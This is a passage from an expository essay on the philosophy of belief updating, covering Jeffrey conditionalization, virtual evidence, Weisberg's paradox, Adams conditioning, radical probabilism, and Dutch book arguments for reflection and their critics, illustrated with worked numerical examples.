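The last row of the table uses virtual evidence, which Judea Pearl recommended in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. You decide how strongly the experience favours one possibility over another, rather than where your credence should end up, and express that as a likelihood ratio. You then multiply your odds by the ratio, as though you had conditioned on some proposition with those likelihoods, without having to say what the proposition is. A ratio of 3:2 takes B from 50 to 60 percent, as Jeffrey's rule did. The same ratio then takes A from 52 to 62 percent, and the order of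 the updates no longer matters because multiplication doesn't depend on order. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) proves that order doesn't matter for updates on "fuzzy" predicates, which can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. It also proves that multiplying the whole predicate by a constant doesn't change the update, so 60:40 and 3:2 are the same evidence.

Likelihood ratios make it much easier to combine the opinions of several people. In another example from *Radical Probabilism*, you want to know whether an ancient artefact came from Earth or from aliens, and your odds on Earth are 3 to 1. A metallurgist thinks her test results are four times as likely if the metal is terrestrial. An anthropologist thinks the style favours aliens by 2 to 1. Multiplying 3/1 by 4/1 and by 1/2 gives odds of 6 to 1 on Earth. You need to ask both experts for ratios because their final probabilities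 would include their own priors. You also need to judge that their opinions are independent of each other and of what you already knew. If the metallurgist had talked to the anthropologist first, you might count some of the evidence twice.

Hartry Field had proposed a similar change to Jeffrey's rule in 1978. He described the input from an experience by a number α, which multiplies the odds on a proposition by e^(2α) whatever they were before. He took α to be a property of the sensory stimulation itself. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that, under this rule, repeating the same glance often enough would make anyone nearly certain. If one look in dim light multiplies the odds on green by 3:2, ten identical looks multiply them by about 58, which takes even odds to 98 percent. That is absurd, since the tenth look in the same bad light adds hardly anything to the ninth. We can answer Garber by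 giving the later looks a smaller α, but then α depends on what the observer has already seen as well as on the stimulation.

Carl Wagner kept Field's mathematics and dropped this physical interpretation. In 2002 he argued that the problem with order comes from treating two changes as the same learning because they end in the same probability. If we describe learning by Bayes factors, the ratios of new odds to old odds, the same two pieces of learning give the same result in either order.

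Wagner's diagnosis seems right for the table. The instruction "Set A to 60 percent" meant a different change when A was at 52 percent than when it was at 50. The diagnosis also explains why Jeffrey could accept virtual evidence without giving up his own rule. The two methods agree on any single change. Ruth's look at the cloth multiplied her credences in green, blue and violet by 7/3, 5/6 and 1/8, so we can describe it as virtual evidence with likelihoods in the ratio 56:20:3.

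Jeffrey gives his rule both ways in *Decision*. In the version with factors, the factor for any proposition A is the average of the cells' factors, weighted by the cells' old probabilities conditional on A. For the sale this is 0.214 × 7/3 + 0.214 × 5/6 + 0.571 × 1/8 = 0.75, so its new probability is 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.42, as before. Someone who had no definite opinion about the colour before she looked but has one now can use the version with probabilities, while someone who can say only how much her opinion has shifted can use the factors.

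### Doubts about the light

Ruth may later learn that the candle stood behind green glass. She should then return to roughly her original opinion of the colour, because almost any cloth looks green under green light. Weisberg argued in 2009 that Jeffrey's rule can't produce this change.

Suppose that before she looks, her credence is 0.3 that the cloth is green and 0.1 that the lighting is green, and she treats the two as independent. After looking, she raises her credence that the cloth is green to 0.7, using Jeffrey's rule on the partition of green and not green. By rigidity, her credence in green lighting is still 0.1 both given that the cloth is green and given that it isn't, so colour and lighting are still independent for her. When she finds the green glass and conditions on it, her credence that the cloth is green stays at 0.7.

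She could try to avoid this by letting her response to the look depend on what she believes about the light. If she finds the glass first, she ignores the look and stays at 0.3. But then the order matters again, because if she looks first and then finds the glass, she still ends up at 0.7. If she uses a fixed likelihood ratio instead, the order makes no difference, but she ends up at 0.7 even when she knew about the glass before she looked. Weisberg's dilemma is that Jeffrey's rule seems able to meet either of two demands only by violating the other. The first, which philosophers call holism, is that what an experience supports should depend on background beliefs. The second is that the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the conclusion.

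Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails. To check this, suppose a green cloth looks green with probability 0.98 in either light, while a cloth of another colour looks green with probability 0.98 under green light but only 0.18 under ordinary light. Ruth's experience then bears on the light as well as the colour, so she should apply the rule to the four combinations of colour and light.

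| | Before the look | After, updating on colour alone | After, updating on colour and light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, ordinary light | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.556 |
| Green, green light | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.062 |
| Not green, ordinary light | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.238 |
| Not green, green light | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.144 |
| Credence in green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Credence in green light | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Credence in green if she then learns of the green light | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

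With the finer partition, finding the glass correctly returns her probability to 0.3. The look also makes her more suspicious of the light, as it should. Because these likelihoods already account for the lighting, she would also reach 0.3 if she found the glass first.

So Weisberg's case does not refute Jeffrey's rule, which applies only where rigidity holds. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, goes further and finds no problem here for the rule or for two rival theories of uncertain belief that Weisberg had also criticised. But the repair requires a very detailed partition. Ruth had to include the lighting when she looked, and she would also have to include every other doubt that might matter later, such as whether she is wearing tinted glasses or has an unnoticed fault in her colour vision. Jeffrey's rule also did not supply the likelihoods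 that produced the right answer. J. Dmitri Gallow thinks this is the real problem. He accepts Weisberg's argument and traces the failure to the fact that neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule provides guidance on evidence whose import depends on the theory one holds. He proposes a holistic updating rule for such evidence, with ordinary conditioning as the special case where the evidence doesn't depend on theory at all.

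### When a conditional belief changes first

In the cloth example, Ruth changed her credences in the cells and kept her conditional credences the same. Evidence can also change a conditional credence. Judy Benjamin, the lost soldier, began with a credence of 1/4 in each of four areas: the headquarters and second company areas in Red territory, and the same two in Blue. She then heard that if she was in Red territory, the odds were 3 to 1 that she was in the headquarters area. She heard nothing about whether she was in Red territory.

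One popular method is to choose, from all the credences that fit the message, those closest to the old ones, as measured by relative entropy. It agrees with Jeffrey's rule when the new information consists of probabilities for the cells. In Judy's case it raises her credence in Blue from 0.5 to about 0.53. Grünwald and Halpern point out that it raises this credence for *any* odds other than even ones, so Judy would know before she heard the odds that they could not make her less confident of being in Blue. Teddy Seidenfeld showed that no larger space exists in which conditioning would give her the same answer.

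In *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, Wagner had already warned against extending Jeffrey's rule by formal analogy. He thinks that any extension needs its own reason for holding certain conditional probabilities fixed. Richard Bradley's proposal, in *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2005), fits that advice. His rule, Adams conditioning, is for cases where only a conditional credence changes directly. Judy sets her credence in headquarters given Red to 3/4 and keeps these fixed:

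- her credence in Red, and so in Blue;
- all her credences conditional on Blue;
- her credences conditional on each of the two areas within Red.

She ends with probabilities of 3/8 and 1/8 for the two Red areas and still has 1/4 for each Blue area. This matches an earlier construction that Grünwald and Halpern report, in which conditioning in a larger space leaves each Blue area at 1/4. *Imaginary Kinematics* (2018) cites a proof that Adams conditioning is the only rule that meets conditions of this kind. Adams conditioning isn't really a departure from Jeffrey's rule, which gives the same numbers when applied to three cells: Red headquarters, Red second company, and Blue.

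Bradley argues that such changes can be basic, meaning that they need not come from conditioning on any fact. He also argues that both rules can fail together, because a change in a conditional belief may be a reason to change an unconditional one, or vice versa. For example, Ruth gives her brother a 0.6 chance of coming to lunch, and a one-in-three chance of bringing his baby if he does. The baby won't come without him, so she gives the baby a 0.2 chance of being there. Then he writes that if he comes, he will almost certainly bring the baby, and she raises that conditional credence to 0.95.

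Adams conditioning keeps Ruth's credence that her brother will come at 0.6 and raises her credence that the baby will come to 0.57. But Ruth knows that the baby has been ill, and she still thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that it will leave the house. She may reasonably conclude that her brother probably isn't coming, and lower her credence that he will to 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. Jeffrey's rule, applied to whether he comes, is unsuitable because her credence that the baby will come if he does has changed. Adams conditioning is unsuitable because her credence that he will come has changed too. Ruth has to decide which of her old opinions she trusts most, and neither rule determines the answer. Bradley concludes that such rules are tools in the "art of judgment" and not valid rules of inference.

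### Choosing the partition

We could still describe Ruth's change of mind about her brother as an application of Jeffrey's rule. There are three possibilities: he brings the baby, he comes alone, or he stays at home. If she treats each as a cell and enters her new credences of 0.20, 0.01 and 0.79, the rule returns those same credences. But she had to reach all three numbers before she could apply the rule, so it didn't help her find them.

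We can do the same for almost any change of belief. As Caprio and Gong report from Diaconis and Zabell, given someone's credences before and after a change, we can construct a partition on which the change follows Jeffrey's rule. The simplest way is to give every possible world its own cell. Within a cell with only one world, a proposition is either true or false, so its conditional probability is 1 or 0 and can't change. To use fewer cells, we can group together all the worlds whose probabilities changed by the same factor. As with conditioning in a larger space, the only changes this leaves out are those that raise a probability from zero.

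The rule can go wrong on a coarser partition, and Jeffrey stresses that even certainty about the data is not enough to justify conditioning on them. Suppose you see that a card from a full pack is a heart. You are now certain that it is red, but if you conditioned only on that, you would give the queen of hearts a probability of 1/26 instead of 1/13. Rigidity holds for the partition into suits but fails for the partition into red and black, and you know to use suits because you saw that the card was a heart.

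Ruth's case is harder. After an hour of thought, her credence in rain has risen from 0.4 to 0.6. If her opinions about the barometer given rain and given no rain have not changed since noon, she has followed Jeffrey's rule on the partition of rain and no rain. If they have changed, she has followed it on a finer partition. She has followed the rule whether she remembered the south-west wind or brooded about a wet lunch, and it can count against either change only if there is an independent reason to fix the partition.

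## Radical probabilism: no fixed rule, but coherence across time

Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule don't help us distinguish Ruth's remembering from her brooding, because we can fit both rules to either change. Jeffrey's mature view requires Ruth's beliefs at noon to agree with what at noon she expects to believe at one o'clock, but it offers no better rule for changing them.

### Judgment without a privileged start

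Jeffrey held that probability judgments need not rest on anything more certain. He wrote that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots", a line Huttegger quotes at the head of his chapter *Radical Probabilism*. Bradley explains in *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* that, on this view, learning about the world also has no ideal, unbiased starting point. Galavotti (1996), in *Probabilism and Beyond*, traces the view to Ramsey and reports that Jeffrey called it "Bayesian", "nonfoundational" and "anti-rationalist".

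In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey explains why he called himself a Bayesian even though he rejected conditioning as a general rule. The philosopher Clark Glymour had defined Bayesians as people who update by conditioning, and Jeffrey answered that in this sense he wasn't one. He pointed out that "Bayes's rule" can mean three different instructions: condition on new evidence, choose the act with the highest expected utility, or start from one particular set of probabilities. Thomas Bayes accepted all three, but Jeffrey called himself a Bayesian because of the second.

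Jeffrey's objection to conditioning as a general rule is the one illustrated by the story of Mayor Dinkins, and he adds an example from Diaconis and Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you give each a probability of about 0.5. After hearing the voice, you raise your probability for Gielgud to 0.9. Definite features of the sound convinced you, but you couldn't list them, and you wouldn't recognise the list if someone else wrote it out. Jeffrey saw nothing irrational in this. We recognise friends' handwriting and the taste of familiar foods in the same way.

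Jeffrey thought of the updating rules as theorems about a pair of old and new credences. He called a rule "unjustifiable" where its conditions fail, even if the rule was his own. Other writers had shown that, on suitable measures of distance, each rule gives the credences closest to the old ones among those that meet its conditions. Jeffrey found this important but didn't accept it as a justification. He said we already knew when the rules were right, so the result showed that these were good measures of distance.

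The lack of a fixed prior follows from this. On the classical Bayesian view, Ruth's credences on any later day are her original credences conditional on everything she has learned since, and anyone who knew both could calculate them. Jeffrey doesn't require that such a calculation exist. Ruth's credences today limit what she may expect of tomorrow's, but they don't determine them. Tomorrow she will use her new credences to bet, choose and form expectations about the day after, even if she couldn't have worked them out from today's.

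### Learning inside a black box

Black-box learning is a change of belief where we assume nothing about how the change happens. We know the agent's credences before and after, but the cause could be an observation, a calculation, a conversation or a mood.

You can still have expectations about what a black box will do before you use it. Before you play the Shakespeare recording, you may think it equally likely that your credence that the actor is Gielgud will end at 0.9 or at 0.1. The average is 0.5, your present credence. But suppose you know that every actor on an old recording sounds like Gielgud to you, so you will end at 0.9 whoever is reading. Your expected later credence is then 0.9 while your present credence is 0.5, so something is wrong even before you play the recording. Either your credence should already be 0.9, or you shouldn't rely on your ear to settle the question.

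A classical Bayesian can accept that other people's updates are hidden from view. The online essay *Radical Probabilism* describes a roommate who conditions perfectly on everything she sees but tells you only a few of her opinions. You can't follow her updates, so to you her beliefs change without a formula, though you can still judge whether they are coherent. Jeffrey proposes looking at beliefs this way without assuming that there are hidden certainties behind them. He would include our own beliefs, since we can often explain only part of why we changed our minds.

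### A Dutch book against expected drift

The martingale condition requires present credence to equal the present expectation of later credence. In symbols, with r standing for each credence in X that you might have later,

P(X) = Σ r · P(later credence in X is r).

*Radical Probabilism* gives a Dutch book against anyone whose current credence differs from their expected future credence. Suppose Ruth's credence in rain on Saturday is 0.5, and she thinks her credence tomorrow is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Her expected credence is then 0.6, so she is open to a Dutch book even though she has no idea what will change her mind.

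A bookmaker pays her 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains on Saturday. He also sells her a certificate that will pay, in dollars, whatever her credence in rain is tomorrow, so a credence of 0.8 pays 80 cents. She thinks 60 cents is a fair price for it. Tomorrow he sells the ticket back to her at her new price, which is exactly what he owes her on the certificate.

| Ruth's trades | Tomorrow's credence is 0.4 | Tomorrow's credence is 0.8 |
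|---|---|---|
| Today she sells the rain ticket | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Today she buys the certificate | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| Tomorrow the certificate pays her | +$0.40 | +$0.80 |
| Tomorrow she buys the ticket back | −$0.40 | −$0.80 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The argument doesn't depend on the figures 0.4 and 0.8. Whatever her new credence is, she receives that amount on the certificate and pays the same amount for the ticket, so the ten-cent gap remains. If she expected her credence to fall instead, the bookmaker would reverse every trade.

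The scheme works only if Ruth has credences about her own later credences and trades at her new price. She could escape by refusing the second trade, but not by misreporting her new price, because a false figure would change the certificate's payout and the ticket's price by the same amount. Even if she never trades, it is odd that she prices the ticket and the certificate ten cents apart today when, whatever happens, they will be worth the same to her by tomorrow.

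### From market prices to reflection

Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, reaches this condition without starting from probabilities. He begins with arbitrage, which means trading so that you take out money today with no risk of a loss tomorrow. In his example, an apple costs $1 today and an orange $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2. You sell one orange now for delivery tomorrow, spend $2 of the $3 on two apples, and keep $1. Tomorrow you can sell one apple for at least the $1 you need to buy the orange you owe, and you still have the other apple.

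According to a theorem from finance, you can make an arbitrage profit if and only if today's list of prices lies outside the *convex cone* of tomorrow's prices. This cone is the set of all lists you can make by multiplying each list of prices that might hold tomorrow by a non-negative number and adding the results. In the fruit market, every list in the cone prices an apple at between one and two times as much as an orange. Today an apple costs only a third as much as an orange, so today's list is outside the cone.

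A list inside the cone is safe because it makes today's cost of any basket the same mixture of the basket's possible values tomorrow. If none of those values is negative, the cost can't be negative either. If today's list lies outside the cone, we can draw a plane between it and the cone, and the direction at right angles to the plane gives the quantities to buy and sell.

Skyrms then replaces the fruit with tickets that pay $1 if a proposition is true, so that prices become credences. Suppose one of the assets is a dollar that is worth $1 today and certain to be worth $1 tomorrow. The multipliers then have to add up to 1, so today's credences must be a weighted average of those Ruth might have tomorrow. This is the same condition that Huttegger found for representing all her possible changes by conditioning in one larger space. We have not yet assumed anything about how she will get from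 today's credences to tomorrow's, or even assumed that these credences obey the probability axioms.

The axioms follow from the further assumption that the truth eventually becomes known and someone settles all the bets, "perhaps on Judgment Day". Every ticket is then worth either $1 or nothing. If A and B can't both be true, a ticket on "A or B" will then be worth as much as a ticket on A plus a ticket on B. Averaging preserves this equality, so credences must be additive. On this account, the ordinary Dutch book, with all its bets placed at once, is a special case of a Dutch book across time.

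Skyrms points out that this assumption is much stronger than any before it. An intuitionist, who ties truth to proof, has no guarantee that such a day will come, and the intuitionist's coherent credences need not obey the classical laws. The special case also has the advantage that the facts determine what a ticket is worth on Judgment Day. In the general case, Ruth's own changed opinion determines what it is worth tomorrow, so a critic could accept ordinary Dutch books and still deny that Ruth has any duty today to agree with the prices she will set tomorrow.

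Tomorrow's credences are also facts, so the market can trade in them. Skyrms thinks probabilities about probabilities, which some philosophers distrust, may be less problematic than ordinary ones. We may never find out whether there was life on Mars, but by tomorrow Ruth will know her credence in it.

He uses two such tickets to derive reflection. A "credence ticket" pays $1 if Ruth's credence in X tomorrow is r. A "joint ticket" pays $1 if her credence tomorrow is r *and* X is true. If tomorrow's credence turns out to be something else, both tickets are worthless. If it is r, the credence ticket is worth $1 and the joint ticket is worth r. In every case the joint ticket is worth r times as much as the credence ticket, so today's prices must be in that ratio too. But the ratio of those two prices is a conditional probability, so

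P(X | tomorrow's credence in X is r) = r,

provided that the credence ticket has a price above zero. This is the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. If we multiply both sides by the probability that tomorrow's credence is r and sum over all the values of r, the left side becomes P(X) and the right side becomes expected later credence. That is the martingale condition, for which Skyrms credits van Fraassen and the statistician Michael Goldstein, who wrote about it in 1983.

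### What reflection adds

Ruth can satisfy the martingale condition for rain and still violate reflection. Suppose her credence in rain at noon is 0.4, and she expects to spend the next hour brooding, which is equally likely to leave that credence at 0.2 or 0.6. The average is 0.4, so the martingale condition holds. But she knows that her mood has nothing to do with the weather, so her noon credence in rain, conditional on ending at 0.6, is still 0.4, while reflection requires it to be 0.6.

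A bookmaker can exploit the difference. He pays her 40 cents for a $1 bet on rain, which is called off and refunded unless her probability of rain reaches 0.6. If it does, he sells the bet back to her for 60 cents. He also sells her, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if her probability reaches 0.6. She loses 10 cents whether or not it does.

This is the Lewis–Teller scheme with a proposition about Ruth's later credence in place of the barometer. The bookmaker no longer needs to know her rule for responding to the evidence. If her credence in rain reaches 0.6, her price for a bet on rain will be 60 cents, because that is what having a credence of 0.6 means.

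The two versions of the hour's thought differ on this test. At noon, Ruth can reasonably say that rain is 60 percent likely, supposing she ends up at 60 percent, if she expects to put together what she knows about the wind and the last few wet days, but not if she expects to brood. The test therefore depends on what she expects at noon to do, as well as on her probabilities before and after. Failing it doesn't necessarily mean that she reasons badly at noon, since someone who foresees an hour of brooding seems right to distrust the result. Philosophers disagree about what such failures of reflection prove.

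A classical Bayesian might say that Ruth is still conditioning, since by Reflection her new credence is her old credence conditional on the proposition that her credence tomorrow will be r. Skyrms agrees that coherence requires this kind of conditioning once we allow bets on later credences. But it can't help Ruth decide what her new credence should be, because she has to arrive at 0.6 before she can learn that she has. So it doesn't give her what C. I. Lewis wanted, which was certainties of sense from which a person could derive her opinions.

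The familiar rules follow if we assume more about what Ruth will learn. Suppose that tomorrow she will get some evidence about A, that the day after she will find out whether A is true, and that whatever she learns on the way bears on other propositions only through A. In Skyrms's example, B has a probability of 0.9 given A and 0.2 given not A. Her credence in B will be 0.9 or 0.2 the day after tomorrow, so tomorrow it must be a weighted average of the two. If tomorrow's credence in A is 0.6, her credence in B must be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, as Jeffrey's rule says. The earlier Dutch book argument for Jeffrey's rule relied on the same premise, that she learns only about A. Skyrms adds that the case for ordinary conditioning needs a similar premise, that she learns only the truth of A.

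### Drift and surprise

The martingale condition forbids an expected drift in belief but allows large changes. Ruth's credence may rise from 0.4 today to 0.9 tomorrow, provided that she thought such a jump unlikely and expected a compensating fall in the other cases. If she gives the jump a probability of 1 percent, for instance, her credence in the remaining 99 percent of cases must average about 0.395.

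There is a limit to how likely she may think a big change is. Credences are never negative, so if she gave a probability of more than 1/2 to reaching 0.8 or higher tomorrow, her expected credence would be above her current 0.4. In general, the probability of reaching a credence of r or more can't exceed P(X)/r. Someone who now puts X at 0.01 may give at most a one-in-ninety chance to being 90 percent sure of it tomorrow. Someone who gives X a probability of 0 can't give any chance to having a credence above 0 later. Apart from a rise from zero, no single change of belief is irrational on this account just because of where it began and ended.

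The Lewis–Teller argument needs an update the agent can foresee. In the barometer case, Ruth gave a fall a probability of 0.5, and rain a probability of 0.6 conditional on a fall. Suppose she has no plan for updating, and thinks that after seeing the barometer fall, her credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. If a bookmaker sells her the conditional bet for 60 cents and buys it back after the fall, he will pay her either 40 or 80 cents, so she may lose or gain 20 cents. The same is true if he takes the other side. A certificate on her later credence wouldn't help him either, because she expects that credence to average 0.6.

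If she moves away from 0.6, she may have learned something besides the fall of the barometer. A classical Bayesian will say she must have, but the bets don't prove that.

Without a rule, she may *happen* to depart from her conditional probabilities, but she may not expect to depart from them in a particular direction. If she thought she would end at either 0.4 or 0.7, her average after a fall would be 0.55. The bookmaker could then combine the conditional bet with a ticket on the barometer and a certificate that pays only if it falls. He would be sure to gain 2.5 cents, which is the five-cent gap multiplied by the probability of a fall.

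*Radical Probabilism* gives an example of a person with no plan for changing his beliefs. He imagines seeing a convincing proof of a famous mathematical claim that he now thinks is false, and says he wouldn't know what to believe until he had considered it carefully. He doesn't seem to have done anything wrong. A bookmaker with no better idea of the outcome than his couldn't guarantee a profit from him.

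### Whether beliefs settle down

Suppose Ruth revises her credence in X every day without end. If each day's credence is her expectation of the next day's, the series is a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a run of fair games. Skyrms argued in 1996 that coherence requires credences to behave this way. By a standard theorem, a martingale that stays between fixed limits, as credences stay between 0 and 1, converges to some value with probability 1.

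A trading argument shows why. Suppose you buy a ticket on X when Ruth's price is 40 cents or less, sell it when her price is 60 cents or more, and repeat. Each round trip earns you at least 20 cents. You can lose only on a ticket you still hold at the end, which cost you at most 40 cents. All these trades are fair by Ruth's credences, so she must expect your average profit to be zero. She therefore can't expect more than 40/20 = 2 round trips, however many days you trade.

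It follows that for any finite number of days, she must give a thousand or more round trips a probability of at most 2/1000. To conclude that she will not swing back and forth for ever, we need countable additivity, the principle that when infinitely many propositions exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Here the propositions are that the thousandth round trip ends on day 1, that it ends on day 2, and so on. The probabilities of any finite number of these add up to at most 2/1000, so by countable additivity the probability that the thousandth round trip *ever* ends is also at most 2/1000. The probability of endless swinging must then be smaller than any positive number we choose, so it is 0.

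De Finetti did not accept countable additivity as a condition of coherence. It follows from coherence if a bookmaker can make infinitely many bets at once. Skyrms thinks it more faithful to de Finetti to allow only finitely many bets at each time, which leads to a principle weaker than countable additivity but stronger than finite additivity. He reports that Zabell, in *It All Adds Up* (2002), recovered a version of the convergence result using this weaker principle.

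The theorem concerns what Ruth must expect and doesn't guarantee what will happen. A coin example in *Radical Probabilism* shows the difference, though the essay uses it to criticise conditioning. Suppose Ruth is sure that a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. She conditions on every toss and is certain that she will eventually settle on one hypothesis. But the coin is actually fair, so the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time, her credence in each hypothesis will return to 1/2, and the next toss will move it to 2/3 or 1/3. She will never settle on either hypothesis, yet she is coherent throughout, because she gave a fair coin a probability of 0.

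The essay treats this as a fault, and argues that a bookmaker could make unlimited profit from someone whose beliefs never stop swinging. As the essay notes, that proof belongs to a different theory, logical induction, which is about programs that have not yet worked out everything that follows from what they know. In that theory, a trader can wait for swings that actually occur. A classical Dutch book must guarantee a profit in every case the agent thinks possible, and Ruth is certain that the swings will stop. Coherence alone therefore doesn't guarantee that her beliefs will be stable in a world she has ruled out.

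### Whether enough is left to guide anyone

Many people find this too permissive. In the imaginary dialogue in *Radical Probabilism*, the classical Bayesian asks Jeffrey how we should update, and Jeffrey answers that we may do it however we want. The Bayesian objects that epistemology should give guidance, that guidance means a formula, and that anyone can predict what a formula will produce. A predictable update has to be rigid, so he thinks he has proved that every good update follows conditioning or Jeffrey's rule.

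The weak step is assuming that someone who has a formula can foresee its results. Someone can follow a fixed procedure for testing whether a large number is prime without knowing the answer until she finishes. Her uncertainty is logical, since she already has all the information she needs. Her probability that the number is prime may be 0.1 before she starts and close to 1 afterwards, and no bookmaker who is equally slow at arithmetic can exploit the change. The essay's author says he would have little interest in Jeffrey's view without such cases, and is surprised that Jeffrey arrived at it without them.

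That reply justifies an agent in having no foreseeable update, but it gives no advice on how to think. For that, the essay distinguishes between continuing to think and interrupting one's thinking. A person who trusts her reasoning will accept whatever she concludes after another hour of it, but she won't trust beliefs rearranged by a psychedelic pill. In Ruth's case, remembering the wind continues her thinking about the weather, while brooding interrupts it.

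But we can use the distinction only if we know which processes deserve trust, and we can't learn that from coherence. The essay concedes that people have no clear specification of what counts as a proper continuation of their own thinking. Two people may both be perfectly coherent and still not trust each other's conclusions, however long each of them thinks.

Coherence doesn't ensure good calibration either. If it rains nine times out of ten when Ruth says 80 percent, a bookmaker can probably make money from her in the long run, but he has to risk some of his own money to do it, so this isn't a Dutch book in the usual sense.

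The objection is fair, but it counts against the classical view too. Conditioning doesn't guarantee calibration, and it produces good beliefs only from a good prior. A classical Bayesian therefore has to explain which priors are good, just as Jeffrey has to explain which changes are good, and the probability axioms don't provide either explanation. Jeffrey's view at least has the advantage of letting a person change a prior she discovers was foolish, which strict conditioning forbids.

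### Subjective probabilities and better judgments

In *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2006), Zynda argues that Jeffrey's view can meet two deeper challenges. One is that it is inconsistent to call probabilities subjective while holding that some judgments of probability are better than others. If Ruth's 0.6 only expresses her opinion, it is unclear how it could be a mistake.

A defender of Jeffrey can answer that a judgment may have a subjective source and still be open to criticism. The person who recognised Gielgud's voice had good reason for his 0.9, even though he couldn't state it. If the reader was Gielgud, that credence was also more accurate than 0.5, by the Brier score or any similar measure. Ruth can also make such comparisons in advance. At noon she can say whether she would rather rely on the opinion she would reach by thinking about the wind or by brooding. Reflection describes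 complete trust in a later opinion.

Before the truth is known, calling one judgment better than another is itself a judgment, which someone else may not share. Jeffrey's label "anti-rationalist" seems fair, because this view, though consistent, will disappoint anyone who hoped for a neutral standard for settling disagreements between coherent people.

The other challenge Zynda considers is that decision theory, as Jeffrey conceives it, has no normative import. If Ruth may hold almost any credences and change them in almost any way, telling her to maximise expected utility seems to forbid very little, because she could defend nearly any choice by changing her mind first.

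Zynda's essay examines the idea that coherence is a kind of consistency, which Jeffrey's earlier comparison of probability with logic helps to explain. Logic rules out holding certain beliefs together but leaves you to choose which to give up. Probability constrains degrees of belief in the same way. If you give A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.8, you don't need an exact opinion about "A and B", but any probability you give it must lie between 0.1 and 0.3. If you then discover that A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A and B" must be 0, so you have to change at least one of your original credences, though the axioms don't determine which.

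On this reading, decision theory rules out certain combinations of beliefs, utilities and choices. Ruth can't give rain a probability of 0.6, keep her utilities, and also choose the garden. Like the constraints of logic, this one can be worth having even though it never picks out a single right answer.

The comparison gives much less support to coherence *across time*. Ruth is logically inconsistent if she believes on Monday both that it will rain on Saturday and that it won't, but not if she believes one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. If coherence is a kind of consistency, we still need a reason why Ruth's credences at noon must be consistent with her credences at one o'clock.

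## The view that rationality makes no demands across time

In 1967 Ian Hacking pointed out that the betting arguments for the probability axioms apply only to the prices a person sets at one time. At noon Ruth priced a bet on rain, conditional on a falling barometer, at 75 cents. If she sees the barometer fall and then offers only 50 cents for an unconditional bet on rain, her noon prices are still consistent with each other, and her new ones may be too. A classical Bayesian who objects to the change needs an assumption beyond those betting arguments.

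The Lewis–Teller Dutch book later provided an argument for that assumption, and van Fraassen extended the argument to the reflection principle. Anyone who still thinks that coherence applies only to beliefs held at the same time has to explain why a sure loss from bets made at two different times isn't a sign of irrationality.

### A couple who disagree

David Christensen explained in 1991 why a guaranteed loss need not show irrationality. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and her husband puts it at 0.4. A bookmaker charges Ruth 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and charges her husband 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. But each of them has coherent credences, and nobody would call either of them irrational just because they disagree. If they share a bank account, they have a practical reason to coordinate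 their bets, but that doesn't show that either has misjudged the weather.

The Dutch book for reflection has an exact counterpart of this kind. In the original, Ruth thought an hour's brooding was equally likely to leave her credence in rain at 0.2 or 0.6, and she gave rain only 0.4 on the supposition that she ended at 0.6. The counterpart replaces her later credence with her husband's *present* one. She doesn't know his credence in rain, but she thinks there is an even chance that it is 0.6. She has a low opinion of his forecasts, so she still gives rain only 0.4 on the supposition that his credence is 0.6.

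| The couple's trades | His credence is 0.6 | His credence is not 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth sells, for $0.40, a $1 bet on rain that is off unless his credence is 0.6 | +$0.40 | $0 |
| If his credence is 0.6, he buys the same bet for $0.60 | −$0.60 | no trade |
| Ruth buys, for $0.10, a ticket that pays $0.20 if his credence is 0.6 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

If the bet is on and it rains, she owes the dollar that he collects, so the weather makes no difference to their total. Ruth may be right to distrust her husband's forecasts. If this loss doesn't count against the couple, we need a further reason why the same loss should count against one person who makes the trades an hour apart.

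Christensen accepted Dutch book arguments in which a person makes all the bets at once, because they show that the person assigns two values to the same thing at the same time. Neither the couple nor a person who changes her mind has to do that.

### The drug and the spaghetti

Christensen also imagined a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Suppose Ruth has just swallowed it, and knows that within an hour she will be 99 percent sure she can fly. Reflection requires

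P(she can fly | her later credence is 0.99) = 0.99.

She is already certain that her later credence will be 0.99, so supposing this doesn't change her current credence, and she ought to be 99 percent sure *now* that she can fly. But any sensible person in her position would keep a credence close to zero, say 0.001.

A bookmaker can exploit the change in her beliefs. He buys from her, for a tenth of a cent, a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly. An hour later he sells it back to her for 99 cents. She loses 98.9 cents whether or not she can fly, far more than the ten cents that brooding cost her. Yet to avoid this loss by satisfying reflection, she would have to believe now that she can fly, which is absurd and could be dangerous. The problem is with the beliefs she will have in an hour, not her present ones.

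William Talbott's example, also from 1991, involves ordinary forgetting instead of a drug. He is eating spaghetti for dinner and is certain of it. He expects that in a year he won't remember what he ate tonight and will have to go by how often he eats spaghetti. If that is one night in ten, reflection requires him to be only 10 percent confident now that he is eating spaghetti. A bookmaker could sell him, for a dollar, a ticket that pays a dollar if he eats spaghetti tonight, then buy it back in a year for ten cents.

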